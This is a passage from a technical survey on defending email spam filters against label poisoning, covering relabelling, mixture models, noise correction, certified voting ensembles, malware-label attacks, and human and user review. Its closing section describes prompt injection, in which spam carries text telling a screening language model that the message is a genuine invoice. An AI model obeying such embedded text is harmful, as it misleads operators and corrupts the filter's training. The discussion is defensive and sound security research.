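Paudice and colleagues left it to future work to study attacks in which the poisoned points support each other. A wrong listing produces this pattern. Suppose the training data contain 55 messages from Hartwell, 50 of them wrongly labelled spam, and Hartwell's messages resemble each other more than anybody else's. With k = 10, about nine of the ten neighbours of any Hartwell message have the wrong label. The method would leave the 50 wrong labels alone and change the five correct ones to spam.

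### Giving the poison its own model

Miller and colleagues blamed the success of poisoning on naive Bayes having a single word distribution for all spam. Their filter can use two instead:

P(message | spam) = β<sub>1</sub>P<sub>1</sub>(message) + β<sub>2</sub>P<sub>2</sub>(message).

P<sub>1</sub> should describe real spam and P<sub>2</sub> the poison, while β<sub>1</sub> and β<sub>2</sub> are the shares of the two kinds and add up to 1. Nobody has marked which messages are poison, so the filter has to infer this while it learns the two distributions. It uses the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, a standard way to separate mixed groups. P<sub>2</sub> starts from the words of known ham, because poison resembles ham. The filter then estimates how likely each spam-labelled message is to belong to each distribution, recalculates both distributions using those probabilities as weights,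 and repeats these two steps until the results settle.

The filter then discards the group that consists mostly of messages that look like ham. It splits the spam class only if adding a second distribution improves the fit enough to outweigh the extra complexity, as measured by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC).

The tests used data from the same TREC 2005 collection as the SpamBayes experiments, with about 8,000 ham and 8,000 spam messages for training. In one test, the filter had already learned from clean data and the poison arrived in a later batch. Ordinary naive Bayes quickly lost accuracy once the attack exceeded 20,000 messages, while the two-part model stayed about 90% accurate at every attack size, up to 100,000 messages. In a harder test, where the poison was in the original training data, the two-part model did about as well as ordinary naive Bayes against small attacks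 and far better against large ones.

These attacks are very large, since 20,000 poisoned messages is two and a half times the number of real spam messages. It is less clear that the method would detect 50 mislabelled invoices. BIC favoured two distributions at every attack size tested above zero, but the second distribution adds about 19,000 word probabilities to the model. By the usual BIC formula, the log probability of the data must rise by about 86,000 to justify this addition. If the second distribution made each word of the poison about seven times as probable, this would take some 43,000 words, or about 150 messages of average length. This rough estimate suggests that a small focused attack could go undetected.

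The method also depends on correctly labelled ham. Miller and colleagues left simultaneous attacks on both classes for future work. Spam that reads like ordinary business mail is another problem, because the filter might put it in the discarded group and learn nothing from it.

### Correcting for a known error rate

If an operator knows how often the labelling rule makes mistakes, the filter can allow for them. Take the earlier case of a rule that mislabels ham at random with probability r and makes no mistakes on spam. Let H and S be the true numbers of ham and spam messages containing a certain word, and H′ and S′ the numbers according to the labels. On average,

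H′ = (1 − r)H and S′ = S + rH.

Solving for the true numbers gives

H = H′ / (1 − r) and S = S′ − H′ · r / (1 − r).

For example, if "meeting" is in 500 ham and 50 spam messages and the rule mislabels 20% of ham as spam, the word will be in 400 messages labelled ham and 150 labelled spam. The correction gives 400 / 0.8 = 500 ham and 150 − 400 × 0.25 = 50 spam, which are the true counts.

Now suppose that the training data contain 5,100 ham messages, and the only wrong labels are on 100 of Hartwell's 105 messages. The overall error rate for ham is about 2%. According to the labels, "Hartwell" is in 5 ham and 100 spam messages. The correction changes these numbers to 5.1 and 99.9, but the true numbers are 105 and 0. The correction removes almost none of the error because it assumes that Hartwell's mail has the same error rate as everybody else's.

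With the error rate for Hartwell alone, 100 out of 105, the same formulas would give exactly the right answer. But an operator who knew that rate would already know that Hartwell's labels were wrong and could fix them.

Another form of correction works on the error rate of the whole filter. If random noise flips every label with probability η, a filter with true error rate e will disagree with the labels at a rate of

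(1 − η)e + η(1 − e) = η + (1 − 2η)e.

The first term covers messages with the right label that the filter gets wrong, and the second covers messages with the wrong label that the filter gets right. Diochnos uses this result to explain why random noise is manageable. If η is below one half, the filter with the lowest true error rate also has the fewest disagreements with the noisy labels, given enough data. The amount of data needed grows with η. It is proportional to 1/(1 − 2η)² in the basic bound that Diochnos proves, so 40% noise requires 25 times as much data as no noise.

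To recover a filter's true error rate, the operator subtracts η from its rate of disagreement with the labels and divides by 1 − 2η. This correction cannot help against an attacker who chooses which messages get wrong labels. In the example above, a filter that classifies everything correctly disagrees with 100 labels, while a filter whose only fault is blocking all of Hartwell's mail disagrees with 5. The correction subtracts the same number from both rates and divides both by the same number, so the bad filter still looks better.

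The attack can hide the error rate too. Diochnos describes a way to find an upper limit on random noise without checking any labels, based on how often the best available filter disagrees with them. Here, the filter that appears best is the one that blocks Hartwell, and it disagrees with 5 of the 10,100 labels. An operator using this method would conclude that about 0.05% of labels were wrong, when the real figure is about 1%. Checking a random sample by hand would give a fairer estimate of the overall rate, but not the separate rate for Hartwell.

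### Practising against wrong labels

*Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach, 2025) presents FLORAL, a method that trains a support vector machine (SVM) classifier against a simulated attacker. A limited number of training examples determine where an SVM places its boundary, and the SVM's own calculations show how much influence each one has.

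In every round, the simulated attacker lists the most influential examples and flips the labels of a random selection of them, which was half of the list in the experiments. The classifier then adjusts slightly to fit the altered labels, and the next round starts with a new list. Because the flipped labels keep changing, the final boundary should depend less on any particular one. The attacker may also flip labels that were wrong from the start back to the right class. The researchers report that this happened to between 25% and 35% of them.

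They tested FLORAL on 50,000 film reviews from the website IMDB, which the classifier had to sort into positive and negative. RoBERTa, a language model, turned each review into a list of 768 numbers for the SVM to use. The researchers flipped the labels of the reviews with the most influence on RoBERTa and then measured accuracy on reviews with correct labels:

| Labels flipped | FLORAL | Ordinary SVM | RoBERTa alone | Neighbour relabelling with an SVM |
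|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91.1% | 91.1% | 91.1% | 91.1% |
| 10% | 90.4% | 90.4% | 90.3% | 90.1% |
| 25% | 89.0% | 88.9% | 86.1% | 87.7% |
| 40% | 86.4% | 85.8% | 77.2% | 70.6% |

In a test with 40% of the labels wrong, the choice of classifier mattered more than the defence. FLORAL did much better than RoBERTa, but so did an ordinary SVM with no defence. FLORAL beat the SVM by about half a percentage point, and three other defences finished within one point of the SVM.

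Relabelling by neighbours, the method of Paudice and colleagues, worked worse here than no defence. At 40% poisoning, it was 15 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary SVM, even though the researchers had adjusted its settings to the amount of poison. Results on Spambase had suggested that relabelling almost cancels out an attack, but that finding does not carry over to every kind of text.

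FLORAL had a clearer advantage on an artificial set of 2,000 points in two dimensions, though the film reviews are closer to email. With 25% of the artificial set's labels flipped, FLORAL's accuracy was 76.8%, compared with 71.7% for the ordinary SVM. On both datasets, the researchers measured accuracy over all examples, which would hardly change if a filter blocked one supplier's email. Bal and colleagues also warn that FLORAL may be less effective against attacks that differ from those it was trained on.

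### Six defences against false antivirus labels

The most relevant test against concentrated poison comes from malware detection. Yang and colleagues, who got antivirus engines to mislabel altered programs, tried six existing defences on the resulting training data. They used the strongest version of the attack, with 100 mislabelled copies for each of 60 target programs. The table gives the share of targets that the detectors still misclassified, averaged over eight detectors:

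| Defence | How it works | Labels from Microsoft Defender | Labels from 13 engines |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 97.92% | 92.08% |
| Spectral Signature | Removes examples that stand out along the main direction of variation in their class | 93.13% | 86.67% |
| Sphere/Slab Filtering | Removes examples far from the centre of their class | 90.42% | 86.19% |
| Beatrix | Looks for unusual combinations of features | 88.75% | 83.10% |
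| Loss-Based Filtering | Removes examples that the model fits badly | 88.54% | 82.14% |
| SCAn | Checks whether a class seems to contain two separate groups | 92.50% | 84.29% |
| DPA | Trains models on separate parts of the data and lets them vote | 88.88% | 86.38% |

Loss-based filtering was the strongest defence for both sources of labels, but with labels from 13 engines the attack still succeeded an average of 82.14% of the time. The published results for the individual detectors average 82.92%, and the other averages for the defences are off by similar or slightly larger amounts. These differences don't change the conclusion.

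The first five defences look for abnormal poison. Yang and colleagues explain that theirs was not abnormal, since the altered files were working programs and detectors treated them as close to normal ones. The files also had no shared hidden trigger, which some of these defences rely on.

The filters discarded the most suspicious 5% of each class, so they could have removed most of the poisoned copies, which made up 3.7% of the data. They evidently discarded many clean files instead. Removing half of the copies would still not have been enough, since attacks with only five copies per target had succeeded more than half the time without a defence. A filter might therefore have to find more than 95 of every 100 copies to protect a target reliably.

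Some combinations of defence and detector did better. Loss-based filtering reduced the attack's success against one detector that turns programs into images from 100% to 55%, and SCAn reduced its success against a detector based on program structure from 90% to 67%. An operator could not have relied on either defence, because both did little for most other detectors.

Email may be somewhat easier, since a filter can use the sender's identity as well as the content. But the reason for the failure applies at least as strongly to a falsely listed supplier, whose messages are genuine.

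### Guarantees instead of tests

A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that a classifier's answer will stay the same if no more than a certain number of training labels change. It does not depend on identifying the poisoned labels or predicting how the attacker will behave.

DPA, the last defence in the table, comes with such a guarantee. It divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each part, and takes a majority vote. One wrong label can affect only one model, and therefore only one vote. If ties count as ham, a ham verdict is safe against

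(votes for ham − votes for spam) / 2

wrong labels, rounded down. With 250 models, of which 230 vote ham and 20 vote spam, a message would still count as ham after any 105 label changes. It does not matter whether those labels are scattered at random or all belong to Hartwell.

Yang and colleagues used only five models. Even a unanimous vote of five is safe against at most two poisoned examples, and the attack used 100 per target. This small ensemble failed, but we can infer little from that about one with hundreds of models. However, each model in a large ensemble gets very little data. For example, splitting 10,000 messages among 250 filters leaves 40 for each.

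Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) found in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* that splitting the training data into so many parts may be unnecessary. The usual guarantee assumes that a single wrong label can always change a model's vote. They instead calculate how many wrong labels it would take to change each model's vote, then combine the results. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, one of their ensembles with 10 models could withstand 219 changed labels for at least half of the images it classified correctly. With 1,000 models, the figure fell to 173.

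The calculation is also possible for a single model. In certain heavily simplified classifiers, the verdict is a vote of all the training examples, each weighted by its similarity to the new example. This makes the most damaging attack easy to find. It changes labels one at a time, starting with the one that contributes most to the current verdict, until the verdict changes.

Suppose a new Hartwell invoice gets a total of +12, where a positive total means ham, and each of Hartwell's 20 earlier invoices contributes +1. Changing the label on one of them turns its +1 into −1 and lowers the total by 2. Six wrong labels bring the total to zero and a seventh makes it negative, so the verdict stays the same with up to six wrong labels. The earlier invoices affect the total most because they are the most similar to the new one, and a false listing would mislabel these same messages.

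On CIFAR-10, some of the single model's correct verdicts were safe even if 1,000 labels (2% of the training data) changed. According to Mohgaonkar and colleagues, the earlier voting method could not guarantee any verdict if more than 500 changed. The exact results hold for neural networks of infinite width and are only approximate for real ones. Among other certificates, one earlier exact method could handle only a few hundred training examples, and another, which trains on randomly altered labels, works with linear classifiers.

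All of these tests used images. For spam, the guarantee would also have to match what the attacker can do. These certificates assume that the attacker changes labels but not messages, and that the model's features are derived from the messages without using the labels. These assumptions fit the case where an innocent supplier's own mail gets the wrong label, but not the case where an attacker writes new messages and sends them from a listed server. Some forms of DPA cover added examples, if a fixed rule decides which part each one goes into.

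The guarantee can also be weakest for the mail that needs it most. A median of 219 means that up to half of the correct verdicts have less protection than that. Verdicts on mail from a new supplier would probably be in that half, because little of the supplier's mail has been correctly labelled.

### Choosing a method

The methods differ in the trusted data they need and in the kind of poison they suit:

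| Method | Trusted data needed | Poison spread over all mail | Poison aimed at one sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| RONI | A clean pool of messages to sample from | Well suited to dictionary attacks | Poorly suited |
| Dynamic thresholds | None | Protects ham, but leaves most spam "unsure" | Probably unsuitable |
| Neighbour relabelling | A small set for choosing the settings | Mixed results | Could make the damage worse |
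| Two-part spam model | Correctly labelled ham | Well suited to very large attacks | Untested, and may miss small attacks |
| Noise correction | A random sample, to estimate the error rate | Well suited if the errors are random | Needs a separate error rate for each sender |
| FLORAL | None for the training itself | Small benefit on text | Untested |
| Voting with a certificate | None, but the attacker's abilities must match the assumptions | Safe up to a known number of labels | Safe up to the same number |

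An operator worried about dictionary attacks could reasonably start with RONI, perhaps along with Mason's suggestion to limit how many words the filter learns from each message. Both are simple, and a message containing most of a dictionary is easy to recognise by its effect on the filter.

Against poison aimed at one sender, a few confirmed messages from each important supplier would be more useful than a larger random sample of trusted mail. RONI could include them in every checking sample, so that it might detect a message that made the filter worse at classifying Hartwell's mail. Nobody appears to have tested this version. It also would not protect mail from a company that has never written to the recipient, because there would be no confirmed messages to check against.

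## What can human review catch?

Human review works best against wrong labels caused by a false listing. Anyone who reads an invoice from Hartwell, the invented supplier, can see that it isn't spam and was labelled as spam only because of its sender. Review does much less against a dictionary attack, because a careful reader will label those messages as spam, as the attacker wants.

Mixed messages, such as the late-delivery note with a suspicious passage in the SpamAssassin example, are harder to review. A reader who calls one spam is right, but the filter will still learn to associate its ordinary words with spam. Reviewers should therefore decide both whether a message is spam and whether the filter should learn from it. A dictionary message, for example, is spam that the filter should not learn from.

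### How accurately do people label mail?

In 2006, volunteers on a public website sorted messages from the TREC 2005 collection, which Nelson and colleagues later used for their attacks. The site showed visitors a picture of a random message along with its full source, and asked them to vote "spam", "ham" or "not sure" (Graham-Cumming, 2006, *SpamOrHam*). After about 207,000 votes, the volunteers agreed with the collection's official labels on 92% of the messages voted on. On another 4%, the votes cancelled out.

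Some of the voters' mistakes were the kind that help a poisoner. They marked electronic greeting cards and a genuine US Airways advertisement as spam, and many believed a fake PayPal message. But they also found errors in the official labels, such as a legitimate message to an alumni mailing list that the collection had labelled as spam.

Cormack and Kołcz (2009), in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, randomly picked two of the votes cast on each of 80,476 messages. The two votes disagreed 10% of the time. If each voter independently makes a mistake with probability x, two votes disagree with probability 2x(1 − x), so x is about 5%. A "mistake" here means a vote against what most voters would say, so differences of taste count as mistakes too.

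Measured against the official labels, single votes marked 10.5% of legitimate messages as spam, but only 4.2% of spam as legitimate. A reviewer with the same error rate would leave a false spam label in place about one time in ten. Plain invoices are probably easier to recognise than greeting cards and advertisements, so the rate for Hartwell's mail should be lower.

Paying people doesn't guarantee better labels. For *Going Mini*, Sculley and Cormack (2009) hired raters through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The raters disagreed with the official labels on 5% of messages in one collection and 16% in another. The group with 5% disagreement was required to have a better record on earlier tasks, but the messages in the two collections may also have differed in difficulty.

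A reviewer can't choose one label that is right for everybody when the message is gray mail, which one person wants and another considers spam. Yih, McCann and Kołcz (2007), in *Improving Spam Filtering by Detecting Gray Mail*, found that the most reliable way to detect it was to look for mass mailings that different users had labelled differently. According to *Personalized Spam Filtering for Gray Mail* (2008), even an optimal filter performs badly on this mail unless it takes each user's preferences into account.

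### What human errors do to a filter

Researchers have disagreed about how much damage these errors do. Sculley and Cormack (2008), in *Filtering Email Spam in the Presence of Noisy User Feedback*, found that imperfect labels could harm or even break filters that were nearly perfect when trained on accurate labels. Their remedies worked against uniformly random errors but less well against errors people had actually made.

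A year later, Cormack and Kołcz argued that much of the apparent damage to the best filter came from errors in the test labels. If 6% of those labels are wrong, a filter with a true error rate of 0.5% will appear to have an error rate between 5.5% and 6.5%. They trained 17 filters on the public's votes and, in one comparison, tested them against the more accurate official labels. A support vector machine set to fit the votes very closely had an error rate of 5.99%. When they changed one setting so that it fitted the votes less closely, the rate fell to 1.82%. This made the filter much more accurate than the votes it was trained on, which differed from the official labels 6.9% of the time.

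Some filters copy a blocklist's mistakes more easily than ordinary human mistakes, which are spread over many messages. In *Autonomous Personal Filtering Improves Global Spam Filter Performance*, Cormack and Mojdeh trained personal filters on the verdicts of a commercial desktop filter, with no human labels. The desktop filter missed 6.64% of spam. At the same false positive rate, a naive Bayes filter trained on its verdicts missed only 0.29%, but a logistic regression filter missed 5.98% because it had learned to reproduce the desktop filter's errors. Cormack and Mojdeh point out that the address of a blocklisted server appears in the message header, where a filter of this kind can learn it.

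### Which messages should people read?

A filter can improve a lot from a few labels if they are for messages that are hard to classify. In another of Cormack and Mojdeh's tests, a personal filter requested labels for such messages, up to a limit of 1,000 out of 123,100. It then missed 0.04% of spam at the desktop filter's false positive rate. The labels in that test were simulated and correct, but Cormack and Mojdeh also ran the filter on one person's real mail from July 2008 to March 2009. It put 3,843 uncertain messages, 1.4% of the total, into a separate folder that the recipient looked through occasionally. With its threshold set to block 0.25% of legitimate mail, the filter missed 0.65% of spam, while SpamAssassin missed 16.7%.

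SpamAssassin's auto-learning trains the filter on messages with extreme scores, but Cormack and Mojdeh note that messages with middling scores are generally more useful for training.

Uncertainty is a less reliable guide to which messages need human review once poisoning has succeeded. In the earlier ten-word example, the filter's score for the legitimate message was still uncertain after 100 poisoned messages, so the filter could have flagged it for review. After 300, the filter classified the message as spam with high confidence, so uncertainty would not have triggered a review.

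It is better to look for messages that a blocklist labels as spam and a content classifier labels as ham. The classifier must not have trained on the blocklist's labels, or it may repeat their mistakes. The reviewer doesn't have to be an expert. To compare two sets of labels, Cormack and Kołcz look only at the messages where the labels differ and count how often an independent third opinion agrees with each set. The third opinion only has to be right more often than wrong. When they compared the official labels with one set of public votes, the third opinion was a second set of votes. It agreed with the official labels 4,068 times and with the first set of votes 1,467 times, which was more than enough to show that the official labels were more accurate.

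Reviewers also have good reason to look at mail from a server that has sent legitimate messages for years and has just appeared on a blocklist. Someone may have broken into the server, or the listing may be a mistake, and a few messages will often show which. Messages that would change the filter more than most also deserve attention, such as very long ones or ones full of names that rarely appear in other mail. Reviewers need the second question for these, because many of them really will be spam.

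### How to spend one hour

The raters in *Going Mini* took 16 seconds per message on average. At that speed, one person can read 225 messages in an hour.

Take the earlier training set in which one blocklist supplied 10,000 spam labels for mail from 200 servers, including 100 messages from Hartwell. A random sample of 225 would contain about two of Hartwell's messages. Now suppose that a separate content classifier considers 400 of the 10,000 messages ham, and that these came from 40 servers. If 90 of them are Hartwell's, a random 225 of the disputed messages would contain about 51 from Hartwell. That is more than anybody needs to read, so the hour is better divided among servers:

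| What the reviewer reads | Messages | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Three disputed messages from each of the 40 servers, or all of them if there are fewer | Up to 120 | 32 minutes |
| Three messages from each of 15 other servers with a good record and a new listing | 45 | 12 minutes |
| The messages that would change the filter most | 60 | 16 minutes |

Reading three messages per server also guards against the reviewer's mistakes. If a reviewer wrongly marks 10% of ham as spam, reading one message from Hartwell leaves a 10% chance of missing the false listing. With three messages and a majority verdict, the chance falls to about 3%. This assumes the mistakes are independent, which is doubtful if one person reads three similar invoices. Giving each invoice to a different reviewer would help.

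If the reviewer finds that Hartwell's mail is legitimate, the operator can withhold all 100 messages from training without anyone reading the other 97. The plan would miss a supplier whose mail the content classifier also misclassified as spam, unless the supplier's server had a good record and had only recently been listed.

### Can users correct the filter from the spam folder?

A user who moves a message out of quarantine gives the operator a free correction, and knows better than any outside reviewer whether the message was welcome. But this works only if users check their quarantine. Nelson and colleagues assumed that the typical user rarely or never does, but gave no data. Virus Bulletin's *More than 50% of users regularly double-check for false positive spam filtering* (2008) reported a poll of over 1,000 visitors to the magazine's website, in which 52% said they regularly checked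 and 12% said they never did. Visitors to a security magazine's website are probably more careful than most people.

Records of what users did are less encouraging. *Shades of Gray* (Isacenkova and Balzarotti, 2014) studied a commercial filter at tens of organisations for six months. The filter quarantined 3.3 million messages that earlier checks had not clearly identified as spam or ham. Users opened about 104,000 of them, or 3%, and approved about 42,000. This is consistent with the poll, because someone can check the folder every morning and open almost nothing.

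The same paper cites earlier findings that 70% of users often judge a message by its sender and subject line alone. That may be enough for them to spot a wrongly filtered invoice from a supplier they know. They are much more likely to overlook a first bid from an unfamiliar company, which is also the kind of message a focused attack can block most easily.

When nobody corrects the spam folder, the filter learns about its mistakes only from the inbox. Sculley (2007) warns that this can severely impair algorithms that update only after a mistake (*Practical learning from one-sided feedback*). An operator can reduce the problem by delivering a small random share of suspected spam to a separate review folder, though users will then see more spam.

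Corrections can also make a shared filter worse. Graham-Cumming describes users who report a mailing list as spam because they want to unsubscribe. If the filter learns from these reports, it may start quarantining the list for everyone. Users who release a phishing message from quarantine can also cause the filter to let more phishing through. He suggests that filters may need separate settings for each user, so that people don't interfere with each other's preferences.

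Attackers can also organise the reports, as spammers did with Gmail. Ramachandran and colleagues analysed four months of votes at a large webmail provider and identified 1.1 million accounts that attackers may have taken over to vote "not spam". They found the accounts by grouping them, and wrongly flagged 0.17%. *Trusting spam reporters* (2008) proposes giving more weight to users whose past reports have been reliable. This makes new fake accounts less useful, but a stolen account may come with its owner's good record. A cautious operator could apply a release to the user's own mail at once, and change the shared filter only when several unconnected users agree.

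### Can the sender appeal?

Senders have a strong reason to report a false positive, but often don't know about it. A rejected message bounces, but a server that accepts a message, labels it spam and trains on it normally doesn't notify the sender. Senders are therefore least likely to complain when the error poisons the filter. A sender who does find out should contact the recipient's mail operator as well as the blocklist, since delisting alone doesn't retrain the filter.

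The filter in Isacenkova and Balzarotti's study automatically replied to each unknown sender with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, and delivered the message if the sender solved it. Senders solved about 166,000 CAPTCHAs, roughly four times the number of messages that users approved.

A solved puzzle is weak evidence about the label. It suggests that a person sent the message, but people send spam too. Legitimate newsletters and automatic invoicing systems, meanwhile, don't solve puzzles. If the sender solves the puzzle, the operator could deliver the message and have someone review the label, without training the filter on the message as ham.

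### Who is allowed to read the mail?

The messages in *Going Mini* came from public collections, so the researchers could pay strangers one and a half cents per rating, including commission. An email provider can't share customers' invoices so freely. Cormack and Kołcz note that even approved assessors can usually view private messages only under restrictive conditions. They suggest asking the original recipients to review an occasional message or spend an hour or two reviewing a set.

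They also tested a method that needs no access to the messages. It combines the outputs of several filters into one set of labels, which was more accurate than the public's votes. They warn that the filters could make the same mistakes, since all of them used only the text. If all the filters had been trained on Hartwell's false labels, they might well produce the same wrong answer.

Privacy can also conflict with auditing. Li, Zhang and colleagues trained their text message filter by federated learning, in which each phone trains on its own messages and shares only its changes to the model. The filter performed about as well as one trained in one place. But if the messages never leave the phone, the operator can't read them to check a label that looks wrong, and only the phone's owner can.

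### Could a language model do the first reading?

A language model could read far more labels than a person and pass only the doubtful ones to a human reviewer. No published study appears to have tested one for checking blocklist labels before a spam filter trains on them, so its error rates are unknown.

Even when the model has a low false alarm rate, most of the labels it disputes can be correct. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 blocklist labels are wrong, and that the model disputes 95 of these but also 2% of the correct labels. It would dispute 293 labels, about two-thirds of them correct. A person could check these in 78 minutes, whereas checking all 10,000 would take more than 44 hours. If the operator skipped that check and relabelled all 293 as ham, 198 spam messages would enter the training data as legitimate mail.

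The sender also writes part of what the model reads. A spammer can include text telling the model that the message is a genuine invoice, and the model may follow it. This technique is called prompt injection. Hartwell's real invoices contain no such text, so a model's assessment should be most useful when an innocent supplier has been falsely listed. The sender of a dictionary message doesn't need prompt injection, because the model would probably label the message as spam anyway, as a person would.

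An operator can limit the damage by letting the model withhold messages from training but never relabel them as ham. A spammer who fooled the model could then keep a new campaign out of the training data for a while, but couldn't teach the filter that the campaign was legitimate. The model would also have to run on the operator's own machines, or the operator would be sending customers' mail to another company.
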